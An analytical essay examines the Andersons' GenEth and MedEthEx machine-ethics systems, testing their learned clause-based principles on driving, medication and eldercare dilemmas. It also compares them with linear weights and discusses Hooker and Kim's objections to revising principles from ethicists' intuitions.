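| | No improvement | Some improvement | Significant improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No harm** | Accept | Accept (virus) | Try again (surgery) |
| **Some harm** | Try again | Try again (chemotherapy) | Try again |
| **Severe harm** | Try again | Try again | Try again |

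The claim holds up, because substituting all 18 cases into the four clauses in both directions gives exactly one recommendation each time. The table also matches Anderson and colleagues' verbal statement of the principle, that the worker should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if it involves any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. They take this as support for Ross's view that nonmaleficence is the stronger duty.

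The achievement is less impressive than it sounds, though, because the training cases were well placed. The antibiotic case is the hardest one in which to accept a fully autonomous refusal, because it involves severe harm and a significant loss of quality of life. If accepting is right there, it is right in the eight easier cases too. The virus verdict also determines the answer in the case with no harm and no improvement, and the chemotherapy verdict does so in three more cases where harm or improvement is greater. Any complete and consistent principle of this form would have to give the same answers in those 12 cases.

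Only two of the 14 cases depend on how MedEthEx generalizes. In both, the patient's refusal isn't fully autonomous and risks harm, but the treatment wouldn't improve the patient's quality of life. MedEthEx recommends trying again to change the patient's mind because its clause for the chemotherapy case has no bound on beneficence. A different principle could reproduce all four expert verdicts and recommend accepting the refusal in these two cases.

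The clauses also differ widely in how many cases they cover. Anderson and colleagues report that the first three cover eight, one and five of the remaining cases, for a total of 14, so the surgery clause adds only its own training case.

### The surplus collision clause

The six driving cases form 15 pairs, and four can share a clause: Cases 1 and 3, 3 and 4, 3 and 6, and 4 and 6. The same negative case rules out each of the other 11. This negative case, the reverse of Case 1, is taking control from a driver who is only steering around an object. Its differentials are −2 for autonomy and 0 for collision, lane, speed and harm.

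Cases 2 and 6 show why so many combined clauses are ruled out. In Case 2 the car takes control to keep in lane, and in Case 6 it does so to protect a person. Taking the lower of their values for each duty gives (0, 0, −2, 0, 0), because the cases have only the override of the driver in common. A clause that covered both would therefore let the car override the driver for no reason, which Case 1 forbids.

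In these examples, the number of clauses mostly follows the number of different reasons for overriding someone's autonomy. A verdict that repeats an earlier reason can often use an existing clause, while a new reason needs a new one. The medication example fits this pattern. If its unprinted differentials are 0, the reverse of the comfort verdict rules out all six pairs, so the principle needs its four clauses.

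The driving principle needs at least four clauses, because no two of driving Cases 1, 2, 5 and 6 can share one. It has five. The extra clause, "collision ≥ 1", covers only Case 4, the hay bale, which has a harm differential of 4 and so also meets "harm ≥ 1". Without the collision clause, the principle would still be complete. It would also still be consistent, because removing a clause can't make a principle cover anything new.

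The minimum number of clauses needed after each of the six driving verdicts is 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4, respectively. GenEth uses the minimum after each of the first four verdicts but more than the minimum after the sixth.

A covering loop can easily leave a clause like this behind. Suppose GenEth built the clauses in their printed order. It would have built the collision clause before the harm clause and set Case 4 aside as covered. It would then have built the harm clause for Cases 3 and 6. The harm clause also covers Case 4, but the loop only checks whether a new clause covers a remaining case, not whether it makes an older clause unnecessary. If GenEth had built the harm clause first, that clause would have covered Cases 3, 4 and 6, and the program would not have needed a collision clause.

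### Removing surplus clauses

A program could remove redundant clauses afterwards by checking, for each clause, whether the other clauses already cover all of its cases. With five clauses and six cases, this takes very little computation.

The program doesn't always find the shortest principle. In a constructed example, the ethicist decides Case 1 and two new cases. In the first new case, a driver is weaving towards a pedestrian, and taking control has differentials of (0, 2, −2, 0, 2). In the second, a driver is speeding towards a pedestrian, and the differentials are (0, 0, −2, 2, 2). If the program covers the first with "lane ≥ 1" and the second with "speed ≥ 1", it can't remove either clause, although "harm ≥ 1" alone would cover both.

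To be sure of finding the minimum number of clauses, the program could try every way of dividing the cases into groups and apply the sharing test to each group. There are 203 ways to group six cases, which a computer can check easily. For ten cases there are 115,975, and the number keeps growing rapidly.

Removing the collision clause would also change what the principle implies beyond the six cases. No other clause has a bound on collision, so collisions would no longer affect the car's choices. In a constructed dilemma, a driver hasn't noticed a crate in the road. Hitting it would damage the car but hurt nobody, and taking control has differentials of (2, 0, −2, 0, 0). The five-clause principle ranks each action above the other, because taking control meets the collision clause and leaving the driver alone meets clause 5. Under the four-clause principle, the car leaves the driver to hit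 the crate.

Leaving out the surplus collision clause might still have led to a better principle, despite this apparent reason to keep it. Anderson and Anderson say that GenEth prompts the user for cases involving duties that the principle doesn't yet represent. Without the clause, the program would have had reason to prompt for a collision case, and the ethicist might have described one like the crate. A verdict to take control in that case would make "collision ≥ 1" necessary and require clause 5 to include a bound on collision. Instead, the surplus clause made the collision duty look represented, although no verdict had tested it separately from harm.

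### Longer principles and their explanations

An eldercare robot has the largest set of duties in the Andersons' work. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, list ten things the robot can perceive, such as a low battery or a patient who has refused medication. The robot uses these to score six possible actions on seven duties: honoring commitments, maintaining its own readiness, minimizing harm, doing good, minimizing non-interaction, respecting autonomy and preventing immobility. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, count eight ethical features but name the same seven.

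Neither account says how many clauses the robot's principle has. A worked example in the 2017 slides gives some idea of what the clauses have to do. The robot chooses to remind a patient to take medication, so reminding has to rank above the other five actions. Subtracting their scores from the score for reminding gives these differentials, with 0 for the three duties left out:

| Reminding compared with | Commitments | Readiness | Good | Autonomy |
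|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Engaging with the patient | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warning the patient | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Notifying an overseer | 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Seeking a task | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

If an ethicist had given these five rankings as verdicts, a single clause could reproduce them all. Reminding is better by 2 on commitments in all five, so each reversed comparison has −2 there, which is below the group's lowest value. Adding actions creates more comparisons but doesn't necessarily require more clauses.

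Adding duties probably adds clauses. If each of the robot's seven duties can prevail by itself in some situation, and a verdict like the one in driving Case 1 keeps those situations in separate clauses, the robot would need about seven clauses. The clause that protects autonomy could then gain an exception for each of the other six duties. The number of clauses also depends on how finely the designers divide the duties. The driving principle has a surplus clause only because it counts collisions and harm to persons as separate duties. Dennis and Fisher point out that the robot's features range from readiness, which is mostly about battery charge, to the abstract "good", and that researchers don't yet understand what makes a feature suitable.

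Anderson and Anderson describe principles as comprehensible, succinct and open to audit. Dennis and Fisher explain that machines need to be able to justify their choices because people may tolerate a satellite navigation system that picks a strange route without explanation, but are less likely to accept an unexplained violation of their privacy.

Part of an explanation stays short however long the principle gets, because a single clause can never have more conditions than there are duties. For example, citing "harm ≥ 1" and the differential of 2 is enough to show why the car takes control in Case 6.

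A principle of this kind can rank each of two actions above the other, so a full explanation also has to show that no clause favors leaving the driver in control. That requires citing one failed condition from every clause. Case 6 has five clauses. Leaving the driver in control scores 0 on lane, collision and speed, where clauses 1, 2 and 4 require at least 1, and its score of −2 on harm fails clauses 3 and 5. The list of failed conditions grows with every clause the program adds. To justify one action over five others, a robot with seven clauses would have to cite 35 failed conditions.

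Surplus clauses can also make an explanation misleading. In Case 4, taking control is better by 1 on collision and by 4 on harm. Anderson and Anderson link the case only to the collision clause, so an explanation based on this link would be that the car took over to prevent a collision. This would leave out the much larger difference in harm to the driver. The harm clause gives the better reason and would also let the car cite Case 6 as a precedent.

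## What a revised principle says about cases nobody has judged

As a precedent, Case 6 gives good support for a car's choice in similar dilemmas. Experts will not have judged most of the dilemmas a machine faces, but the principle may still rank the actions.

### Provisional verdicts

GenEth is designed to keep its bounds low, so a clause usually covers far more than the cases that produced it. For example, three decided cases meet the driving clause "harm ≥ 1", and in each the better action gains at least 2 on harm and loses 2 on either autonomy or speed. But the clause favors any action that is better by at least 1 on harm, even if that action is as bad as possible on the other four duties.

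Anderson and Anderson accept that the principle's rankings of untested cases are provisional, and they expect further cases to refine the principle. In 2013, they showed why the rankings must be provisional with a single-duty example in which the first rule also covered ties. Their defense is reasonable when an ethicist spots a wrong ranking, because the ethicist can then enter the right verdict and have GenEth relearn the principle.

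That works well for ethicists trying out a principle at a desk, but less well for a car on the road, because someone has to notice the mistake and report it. If the car takes control when it shouldn't and nobody gets hurt, the case may never reach an ethicist. The defense also conflicts with another of Anderson and Anderson's commitments, that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. The principle can't be used to determine whether ethicists would agree about a dilemma they haven't seen.

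The published examples allow a rough check of provisional rankings. For each new case, the ranking from the principle learned on earlier cases can be compared with the ethicist's verdict. Driving Cases 2 to 6 and the last three medication cases provide eight comparisons. The comparison for Case 6 has to use the principle learned from four cases, because Anderson and Anderson don't print the one learned from five.

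| Ranking before the new verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Right action preferred | Driving 3 |
| Each action above the other | Medication: comfort |
| Wrong action preferred | Driving 2, 4, 5 and 6; medication: symptoms and no response |

Without the relevant verdict, the principle still gave a ranking in all eight comparisons, and six of those rankings were wrong. This is not an estimate of the error rate in ordinary dilemmas, because these cases differ from the earlier ones, which makes them useful for training, and GenEth had specifically prompted for two of them.

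### A principle that always answers

The finished five-clause driving principle covers every pair of actions. If two actions differ on lane, collision or harm, the one that does better on that duty meets clause 1, 2 or 3, because each of these clauses requires only an advantage of 1 on a single duty. If the actions are equal on all three but differ on speed, the better one meets clause 4. If they differ only on autonomy, the one that respects autonomy more meets clause 5, and if they don't differ at all, both meet clause 5.

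We can count how many of these answers the six verdicts support. In the driving dilemma, taking control always scores 2 lower on autonomy than leaving the driver in control. The differentials for collision, speed and harm each range from −4 to 4, and those for lane from −2 to 2, which gives 9 × 9 × 9 × 5 = 3,645 possible comparisons between the two actions. The verdicts settle a comparison if one action's differentials are at least as high on every duty as those of the preferred action in a decided case, because any complete and consistent principle of this form must then prefer that action.

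| Ranking by the five-clause principle | Settled by the six verdicts | Not settled |
|---|---|---|
| Take control | 295 | 220 |
| Leave the driver in control | 465 | 90 |
| Each action above the other | 0 | 2,575 |
| Neither action above the other | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 760 | 2,885 |

The verdicts settle about a fifth of the comparisons, but the principle gives a ranking for all of them. In 71% of the comparisons, it ranks each action above the other. These counts follow from the published clauses and don't appear in the Andersons' papers. They give every combination equal weight, although many would rarely or never occur on a real road.

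Simple dilemmas have the same problem, though. In 14 dilemmas, taking control is better on one duty, worse by 2 on autonomy and equal on the other three. The better duty is collision in four of them, lane in two, speed in four and harm in four. The principle ranks only taking control higher in seven of the 14. In the other seven, including all four about collisions, it ranks each action above the other. MedEthEx gave exactly one recommendation in each of its 18 possible cases, but its dilemma was much narrower.

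### A scraped trailer and an injured cyclist

Some of these two-way rankings are hard to defend. In a constructed dilemma, a car steering itself can swerve to avoid scraping a parked trailer, but would then hit a cyclist. Swerving is better by 1 on collision and worse by 4 on harm, so its differentials are (1, 0, 0, 0, −4), in the order collision, lane, autonomy, speed, harm. This meets clause 2, which requires a collision differential of at least 1 and sets no condition on harm. Staying on course has differentials of (−1, 0, 0, 0, 4), which meet clause 3.

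Liao and colleagues conclude that when two clauses favor opposite actions, neither action is ethically preferable. Anderson and Anderson let a machine choose freely among the actions that share the top rank. On this reading, the car is allowed to hit the cyclist to save the trailer's paintwork.

Treating a two-way ranking as a tie makes sense if the two actions are about equally good. But such a ranking can also come from clauses that overlap by accident, as in the earlier medication example. A program can detect the overlap by testing the principle in both directions, and it could then refer the decision to a person instead of picking either action.

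The eldercare robot's ten-clause principle, which Liao and colleagues print, has an overlap similar to the driving principle's. Suppose one action is better by 1 on preventing immobility, worse by 4 on harm and equal on the other duties. That action meets the second clause, and the other action meets the tenth. Unlike the driving principle, the robot's principle also has cases where neither action meets any clause, for example when one is better by 2 on honoring commitments, the other is better by 1 on harm, and they are equal on everything else.

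### Ties that don't add up

A machine with more than two options has to combine pairwise rankings. Anderson and Anderson wrote in 2014 that a principle can define a transitive relation that sorts actions into groups ordered by preference, with actions in the same group equally preferable. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C.

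The driving principle doesn't define such a relation. Three constructed actions score 0 on everything except lane and harm, where a scores (0, −1), b scores (−1, 2) and c scores (1, 1).

| Comparison | Lane and harm differentials | Clauses met |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | (1, −3) | 1 |
| b over a | (−1, 3) | 3 and 5 |
| b over c | (−2, 1) | 3 |
| c over b | (2, −1) | 1 and 5 |
| a over c | (−1, −2) | None |
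| c over a | (1, 2) | 1, 3 and 5 |

The principle ranks action a above b and b above c, but it doesn't rank a above c. Treating two-way rankings as ties doesn't fix this. Action a would tie with b, and b with c, so all three should tie, but the principle ranks c above a and not the reverse.

This can affect which action a machine performs. Liao and colleagues count an action as a solution if it comes first in some ordering of the options, and they write their example as a chain in which each action ranks above the next. If that is all an ordering requires, then a, b, c is an ordering and a is a solution, even though c is better than a on both duties. A simple program could also wrongly choose a if it considered c, then b, then a, and replaced its current choice whenever the principle ranked the next action higher.

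The two-way rankings cause the whole problem. If only one-way rankings count, the driving principle is transitive. One action beats another outright only if it meets three conditions:

- It is no worse on collision, lane or harm.
- It is no worse on speed, unless it is better by at least 2 on harm.
- It is better by at least 2 on lane, autonomy, speed or harm.

If one action beats a second outright and the second beats a third, adding the duty differentials from the two comparisons shows that the first action also beats the third. The second comparison can cancel the first action's lead on autonomy or speed, but only if it adds a lead on another duty that remains in the total.

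A machine could therefore discard every action that another one beats outright and choose from the rest. In the example, it would discard a and keep b and c. In another 2014 paper, Anderson and Anderson say that the principle arranges actions in a "partial order". This fits the procedure better than ordered groups of equals do, because a partial order can leave two actions unranked relative to each other.

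In the one situation that Liao and colleagues work through, the eldercare robot's principle ranks each of the 15 pairs of actions in only one direction. Together, these rankings put the robot's six actions in a single order, with warning the patient first. But one situation can't show that the principle is transitive in others.

### A bound that is too tight

Sometimes a principle decides too much because a bound is higher than the verdicts require. In the driving principle, for example, clause 5's speed bound is −1, although −3 would be enough. Anderson and Anderson describe a learned principle as "no more specific than needed" to fit its training cases, and this bound doesn't meet that standard.

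The extra two steps affect drivers who are speeding less than the driver in Case 5. Suppose taking control is better by 2 or 3 on speed, worse by 2 on autonomy and equal on everything else. With the published bound, the system takes control because leaving the driver in control fails clause 5. With a bound of −3, leaving the driver in control would satisfy the clause, and the principle would rank each action above the other. The system therefore takes control in these cases because of the tight bound, although none of the six verdicts requires it.

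The published bound would be the lowest possible if Case 5 scored 1 and −1 on speed instead of 2 and −2, so the program may have learned from a different version of the case, though this is only a guess.

A bound like this is harder to notice than an overlap between clauses, because the principle is complete and consistent and its ranking of the moderately speeding driver looks like any other. To find the problem, the program would have to lower each bound in turn and check whether the clause then covers a negative case.

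### The cases GenEth asks for

GenEth doesn't just wait for counterexamples. Anderson and Anderson explain that it can suggest several kinds of cases for the user to enter:

- a case in which the opposite action from an existing case is right
- a case that contradicts an existing one, with the same features to the same degrees but a different verdict
- a case that involves a duty, or a combination of duties, that the principle doesn't yet represent

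In the medication dialogue, the first kind of request led to the comfort case and the third to the symptoms case.

These requests are useful early on, when the program lacks duties and every verdict so far has favored the same action. They would help less with the finished driving principle. The ethicist has already preferred taking control in four cases and leaving the driver in control in two, so a request for the opposite verdict might not produce anything new. Answering a request for a contradiction would require a copy of an old case with a different verdict, but the dilemma about the trailer and the cyclist isn't a copy of any decided case. All five duties already appear in the principle, so there are none left to ask about.

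Asking the ethicist for a case with a new combination of duties could work. Anderson and Anderson don't specify when a principle counts as representing a combination. If the duties have to appear together in a clause, GenEth would still lack every combination of collision with one of the other four duties, because collision appears only in a clause of its own. Asking for a case about collision and harm might then lead the ethicist to one like the cyclist case.

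The other two faults would probably go undetected. The example with a, b and c involves only lane and harm, and the tight bound involves speed and autonomy. Clause 5 contains all four duties, so nothing would trigger GenEth to request a case about either combination.

The program could search for the faults directly by testing all 3,645 comparisons in both directions, then show the ethicist some of the pairs in which each action is ranked above the other. Dennis and Fisher argue that ethical rules need careful verification because people can make mistakes both in programming the rules and in expressing them to reflect human values. A list of such pairs would help with the second kind of mistake, since an ethicist who saw the cyclist case on it would know at once that something was wrong.

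How close a dilemma the program picks also matters. Suppose the ethicist decides that the car should scrape the trailer and spare the cyclist. The least restrictive repair adds "harm ≥ −3" to the collision clause, but the principle would still rank each action above the other if the cyclist's injury made a difference of 3. If the ethicist had instead judged a case where the difference was only 1, and still preferred to scrape the trailer, that verdict would also have settled the cases with more serious injuries. The program should therefore ask about the smallest injury that the ethicist would still scrape the trailer to prevent.

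### The Ethical Turing Test

The Andersons' main evidence about new cases comes from their "Ethical Turing Test", named after Alan Turing's proposal to judge machine intelligence by comparing a machine's answers with a person's. Ethicists and the program choose between actions in the same dilemmas, and the program passes if enough of its choices match the ethicists'.

Anderson and Anderson gave 28 multiple-choice questions to five ethicists, including the one who worked on the project. The questions covered medication reminders, refusals of medical treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. About 60% of the questions came from the training cases. The driving section included the six training cases and two new ones, the mildly speeding driver and the hay bale case without the vehicle close behind.

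The five ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers (88%). The project's ethicist agreed on all 28 questions. Anderson and Anderson found this unsurprising for the training cases and reassuring for the new ones. The other four ethicists disagreed with the program three, three, four and seven times. Without the project's ethicist, agreement was 95 out of 112 (85%).

The overall score is hard to interpret because it includes the training questions, on which the principles had to match the project's verdicts. The outside ethicists' answers to those questions show whether they share the verdicts, not whether the program generalizes well. The 11 new questions test generalization better, but they account for only 55 of the 140 answers. Even if all 17 disagreements fell on these questions, agreement on them would still be 38 out of 55, or 69%.

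Anderson and Anderson also report that the panel agreed with the program unanimously in 17 dilemmas and by a majority in the other 11, which they take as evidence of a consensus. But those 11 dilemmas produced 17 disagreements, with at most two in each, so the panel split three to two in six of them. Since the project's ethicist always sided with the program, the four outside ethicists were evenly divided in those six. By Anderson and Anderson's own standard, a machine arguably shouldn't decide such dilemmas. They say the most contested domain was refusals of treatment, where they think people are less likely to use an autonomous system.

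Disagreements can also come from how a dilemma was scored rather than from the principle. The ethicists read a description, while the program works from the degrees someone assigned to each duty. Anderson and Anderson expect better results if the questions are reworded to point more clearly to the ethical features. That might remove misunderstandings, but it could also steer the ethicists toward the features the program already uses.

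Two of the driving principle's faults would be hard to detect with this test. The driving questions compare only two actions, so they can't reveal a failure of transitivity. Anderson and Anderson also don't explain how they would score a dilemma in which the principle ranks each action above the other.

The test's main limitation is that it doesn't measure the effect of revisions. Anderson and Anderson say that it can provide evidence of "incremental improvement" as the number of matches increases, but they report results for only one version of each principle. A revised principle always matches the ethicist's new verdict on the case it concerns, because GenEth has to reproduce that verdict. The revision could still make other rankings worse, as in the earlier example where a lenient verdict on mild speeding weakened the protection for a fast drive to hospital.

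To measure this, the researchers would need a fixed set of dilemmas that they never used for training. They could collect the ethicists' answers once, compare them with the principle's rankings before and after each new verdict, and count how many rankings changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. They should count two-way rankings separately, because a machine that chooses freely between tied actions could get those dilemmas right or wrong by chance.

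## Revising clauses compared with revising weights

A simpler kind of rule gives every duty a weight, multiplies each duty's differential by its weight and adds the results. The first action is preferable if the total is above zero, the second if it is below zero, and the two tie at zero, so the rule never ranks each action above the other. When a verdict contradicts this rule, the program changes a weight instead of a bound.

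Anderson and colleagues rejected linear weights in 2006 because they thought such weights couldn't express the relationships between duties. They didn't know whether those relationships are transitive, or whether some groups of duties behave differently from others, and they wanted a form of rule that left both questions open. In 2014, Anderson and Anderson wrote that their 2006 work on MedEthEx had formally proved this limitation.

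The claim is true of MedEthEx's four training cases as scored, but this depends heavily on the scoring, and the claim is false for both of GenEth's published examples. The calculations below are not the Andersons'. They use only the published cases, and the medication example assumes the same zeros as before.

### Four verdicts that no weights reproduce

Let n, b and a be the weights on nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. Each verdict requires the preferred action's total to be above zero, which puts one condition on the weights.

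| Case | Differentials | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | (−4, −4, 3) | 3a > 4n + 4b |
| Virus | (0, −2, 2) | a > b |
| Chemotherapy | (2, 2, −2) | n + b > a |
| Surgery | (0, 4, −2) | 2b > a |

If two cases both have totals above zero, any sum of them does too. That makes the proof short:

1. The antibiotic case plus twice the chemotherapy case is (0, 0, −1), so a must be negative.
2. Twice the virus case plus the surgery case is (0, 0, 2), so a must be positive.

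No number is both, so no weights reproduce all four verdicts. The first step is enough for anyone who rules out a negative weight on autonomy, which would count respect for autonomy against an action. In the chemotherapy verdict, 2 points each of nonmaleficence and beneficence outweigh 2 points of autonomy. With weights, doubling every score doesn't change which side wins, so 4 points of each must outweigh 4 points of autonomy. But in the antibiotic verdict, 4 points of each don't outweigh even 3 points of autonomy.

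Clauses can reproduce the two verdicts because they don't have to scale trade-offs up this way. The earlier test for clauses adds decided cases in pairs, and a set of verdicts fails if any sum has no positive number. The corresponding test for weights, a standard result about linear inequalities, adds any number of cases and any number of copies of each. This test is harder to pass, so clauses can reproduce every set of verdicts that non-negative weights can, and some that weights can't.

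### The numerical scale

The conflict depends on the autonomy score for accepting a fully autonomous refusal. If that score were 5 instead of 2, the autonomy differential in the antibiotic case would rise from 3 to 6, and weights of 2, 2 and 3 would reproduce all four verdicts, with a total of 2 in each case.

The chemotherapy verdict requires n + b to be larger than a, so the patient's loss in the antibiotic case, 4n + 4b, is always more than 4a. Any autonomy differential above 4 would allow weights that fit both verdicts, but MedEthEx's degrees run only from −2 to 2, so no differential can exceed 4.

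Weights of 2, 2 and 3 also give the same recommendation as MedEthEx in 17 of the 18 possible cases. The exception is one of the two cases that the four verdicts don't settle. In that case, which has some harm and no improvement, the weights recommend accepting the refusal. Matching MedEthEx in all 18 cases requires an autonomy differential above 6 for fully autonomous refusals. For example, weights of 11, 6 and 10 do so with a differential of 7.

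Changing the score until the weights work is legitimate because the original numbers stand for descriptions such as "fully autonomous", which don't determine how large the difference between 3 and 2 should be. Clauses depend much less on the choice of numbers, because each bound compares differentials on one duty only. If the 3 became a 6, MedEthEx's published clauses would give the same 18 recommendations without being revised. They still depend somewhat on the scale, since a differential is calculated by subtracting one degree from another.

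The four cases therefore show that these verdicts have a non-linear relationship when scored on this scale, but not that the duties themselves do. A program that used weights could handle the failure as GenEth handles a contradiction, by asking the ethicist whether a wider scale or a new feature would remove it.

### The driving and medication verdicts

Anderson and Anderson repeat the claim about weights in the same 2014 paper that presents the six driving cases, yet weights reproduce all six. In the order collision, lane, autonomy, speed, harm, weights of 1, 2, 1, 1 and 2 give these totals:

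| Case | Differentials | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) | 2 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) | 4 |
| 4 | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) | 7 |
| 5 | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) | 2 |
| 6 | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) | 2 |

A set of weights can also satisfy the four medication verdicts. Weights of 4 for harm, 2 for benefit, 3 for autonomy and 2 for interaction give a total of 2 in every case.

The driving weights avoid some of the five-clause principle's worst results. When the car could save a trailer's paintwork by hitting a cyclist, the principle ranked each action above the other. Under the weights, hitting the cyclist scores 1 − 8 = −7. The rankings they produce are also transitive, because actions are compared by their total scores.

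However, the six verdicts don't determine the weights. The collision weight could be 0 or 100 without changing any of them, since only Case 4 involves collision and its harm differential is large enough to decide the verdict. The surplus collision clause concealed this gap. In the dilemma about the unnoticed crate, the car takes control if the collision weight is 2, the two actions tie if it is 1, and the car leaves the driver alone if it is 0.

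### What a counterexample changes

In the constructed verdict on mild speeding, the ethicist would leave the driver in control. The differentials are (0, 0, 2, −2, 0), and the driving weights give a total of 0, which is a tie. Lowering the speed weight from 1 to 0.6 produces the ethicist's verdict and leaves the other six verdicts unchanged. Any speed weight between 0.5 and 1 would work if the other weights stay the same.

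The change affects every dilemma in which speed matters, including ones that don't involve autonomy. In another constructed dilemma, a car steering itself is above the speed limit, and slowing down promptly would cause the car behind to bump it without hurting anyone. Slowing down is better by 3 on speed and worse by 2 on collision. The total was 1 before the revision and is −0.2 after it, so the car no longer slows down, even though the ethicist said nothing about speeding and collisions.

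The five-clause repair can change a ranking only if the two actions differ by 1 or 2 on speed, so it doesn't change the rankings in this dilemma. Preserving them has little value here, because the principle already ranked each action above the other.

The wider effect of revising weights can be an advantage. In the constructed dilemma about a driver racing to hospital far over the limit, relearning the clauses after the mild-speeding verdict removed the protection for the passenger's life. Revising the weights instead lowers the total for taking control in that dilemma from −2 to −3.6. When an ethicist is more lenient about speeding, the revised weights make the rule more lenient about speeding everywhere, as the ethicist would probably expect.

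The program still has to choose which weight to change. It could have raised the autonomy weight to 1.5 instead of lowering the speed weight and still reproduced all seven verdicts. But that would have turned a tie over a slightly drifting driver into a ranking that favors leaving the driver alone, while lowering the speed weight keeps the tie.

Clauses are easier than weights to trace to their cases, which Anderson and Anderson count as an advantage. Weights can be traced too. After the revision, a program could report that speed must count for more than half as much as autonomy because of Case 5, and for less than autonomy because of the mild-speeding verdict. Tracing is harder with weights because a single total can depend on all of them, and therefore on verdicts about quite different dilemmas.

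Some counterexamples can't be repaired with weights. Suppose an ethicist gives three constructed verdicts, each about a difference of 1 on two duties: avoiding a collision matters more than staying in lane, staying in lane matters more than keeping to the speed limit, and keeping to the speed limit matters more than avoiding a collision. No weights can satisfy all three, and rescoring a difference of 1 doesn't help because the cycle remains. The verdicts still pass the pairwise test, so GenEth could learn clauses for them without detecting the cycle. If a machine then had three options, each better on one of the duties, every option would lose to another. For verdicts like these, a rule that can't express them is more useful, because its failure prompts the ethicist to re-examine the cases.

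### Decision trees and other learners

Anderson and Anderson considered other methods that can handle non-linear relationships, including support vector machines, which separate positive from negative examples with a boundary that can be curved. They objected that the resulting model explains almost nothing. Someone would have to extract rules from it afterwards, and those rules might overlap, leave some inputs uncovered, or require the researchers to set aside some of their few training cases.

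The objection about explanation holds for curved boundaries but not for a plain weighted sum. In driving Case 6, the explanation is simply that harm counts 4 in favor of taking control and autonomy counts 2 against. The complaint about extracted rules also applies to the Andersons' own principles, which have overlapping clauses and sometimes leave a pair of actions unranked.

A decision tree tests an example against a series of conditions, such as whether its harm differential is at least 1, until it reaches a verdict. Anderson and Anderson grant that tree learning seems more rigorous than their method, but they say the tree's rule for the driving cases covered fewer untested pairs and was harder to understand. Coverage is a doubtful reason to prefer GenEth, since its principle gains much of its coverage by accepting both orders of the same pair. A better reason is that a path through a tree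 can include an upper limit on a duty, so the tree could reject an action for doing too well on that duty, as MedEthEx's "favors" condition did.

Anderson and Anderson group two other projects with casuistry, the practice of settling new dilemmas by comparing them with old ones. Marcello Guarini trained a neural network to classify cases of killing and allowing to die, and Bruce McLaren's program for engineering ethics retrieved relevant principles and past cases without judging the new one. Anderson and Anderson avoid case-based reasoning because it wouldn't produce a general principle. They don't discuss its benefit for revision, which is that a program that only retrieves cases can store a contrary verdict without changing any rule, though the person who reads the results must still balance the duties.

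### Objections to revising by intuition

Revising clauses and revising weights both change the rule in response to an ethicist's verdict. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) argue that machine ethics shouldn't rely on such verdicts. They write that people's moral intuitions respond to irrelevant details of a situation, and that professional ethicists' intuitions are not significantly different from anyone else's.

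Their evidence about ethicists is weak. They concede in a footnote that the review they cite covers studies of whether ethicists' behavior matches their beliefs, not direct studies of their intuitions. Someone can judge a dilemma well and still behave badly. Their point about irrelevant details is more serious. Comparing verdicts can expose an intuition that varies from case to case, but not a bias that affects every verdict in the same direction. Asking more people would reduce the influence of one ethicist's quirks, and *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018) similarly proposes learning a model of society's preferences. But this wouldn't remove a bias that most people share.

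Hooker and Kim also see an inconsistency in building autonomous cars to avoid human error and then relying on human intuition to program them. But the errors are different, because a tired driver has a second to react, while an ethicist can think about a case for a week, compare it with others and withdraw the verdict later.

Hooker and Kim's third objection concerns dilemmas where ethicists disagree. The Andersons would keep machines from deciding these, but Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may have no way to avoid a choice, since doing nothing is also a choice. An adviser like MedEthEx can hand the decision to a person, but a car about to hit something can't. The Andersons suggest one possible answer, which is to attach a probability to each clause based on how large a majority of ethicists supported its training cases. A car that has to act could then follow the better-supported clause,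 although this would abandon the rule that machines shouldn't decide contested questions.

### Ten thousand shareholders

One of Hooker and Kim's objections concerns how autonomy is scored. A company could send a manager to prison by testifying falsely against her, which would satisfy the media and raise the share price. They argue that if 10,000 shareholders each gain 1 point of benefit, the violation of her autonomy has to score −10,001 to outweigh the gain. With one shareholder, −2 would be enough. They see no reason why her autonomy should be worth more when more people would profit from violating it.

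This is a strong objection to weights. In a constructed example, the ethicist adds a verdict against the false testimony to the medication verdicts. The debilitating-symptoms verdict requires autonomy to weigh less than twice as much as benefit. The autonomy differential would then have to exceed 5,000 to protect the manager, and doubling the number of shareholders would double that threshold.

Clauses don't add duties together, so they can avoid the problem. Let refusing to testify be better by 4 on autonomy, whatever the number of shareholders. The medication principle initially gets the case wrong, because the clause "benefit ≥ 3" favors the false testimony and no clause favors refusing. But one verdict is enough to repair it:

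- "benefit ≥ 3" becomes "benefit ≥ 3 and autonomy ≥ −3", which excludes the false testimony.
- A new clause, "autonomy ≥ 3", covers refusing to testify.

Neither bound refers to the number of shareholders, so the repair works for a company of any size. But the principle protects the manager only after an ethicist has thought of her case. Anderson and colleagues include the number of people affected when they set a duty's degree, so large benefits of this kind could easily occur.

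### Scores that an ethicist gets wrong

Hooker and Kim also dispute a score in the comfort case. They argue that notifying the overseer may go against the patient's wishes but doesn't stop the patient from doing anything, so it doesn't violate autonomy. If they are right, the autonomy differential is 0 and the case becomes (0, −2, 0) for harm, benefit and autonomy. Not notifying then has no advantage on any duty, so GenEth's plausibility check would reject the verdict. The program can't detect that a score is wrong, but it can show that a verdict depends on the score. The Andersons can reply that autonomy includes having one's wishes respected, but that is a claim about what autonomy means, and no training case can establish it.

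Their own proposal tests the reasons for an action instead of learning from verdicts. To pass the main test, the agent must be able to rationally believe that those reasons would still apply if everyone who had them acted the same way. Stealing a watch because the shop is unguarded fails, because shops would install security if everyone did it. A separate test rules out actions that interfere with other people's rational plans. The machine then chooses the most beneficial of the actions that pass.

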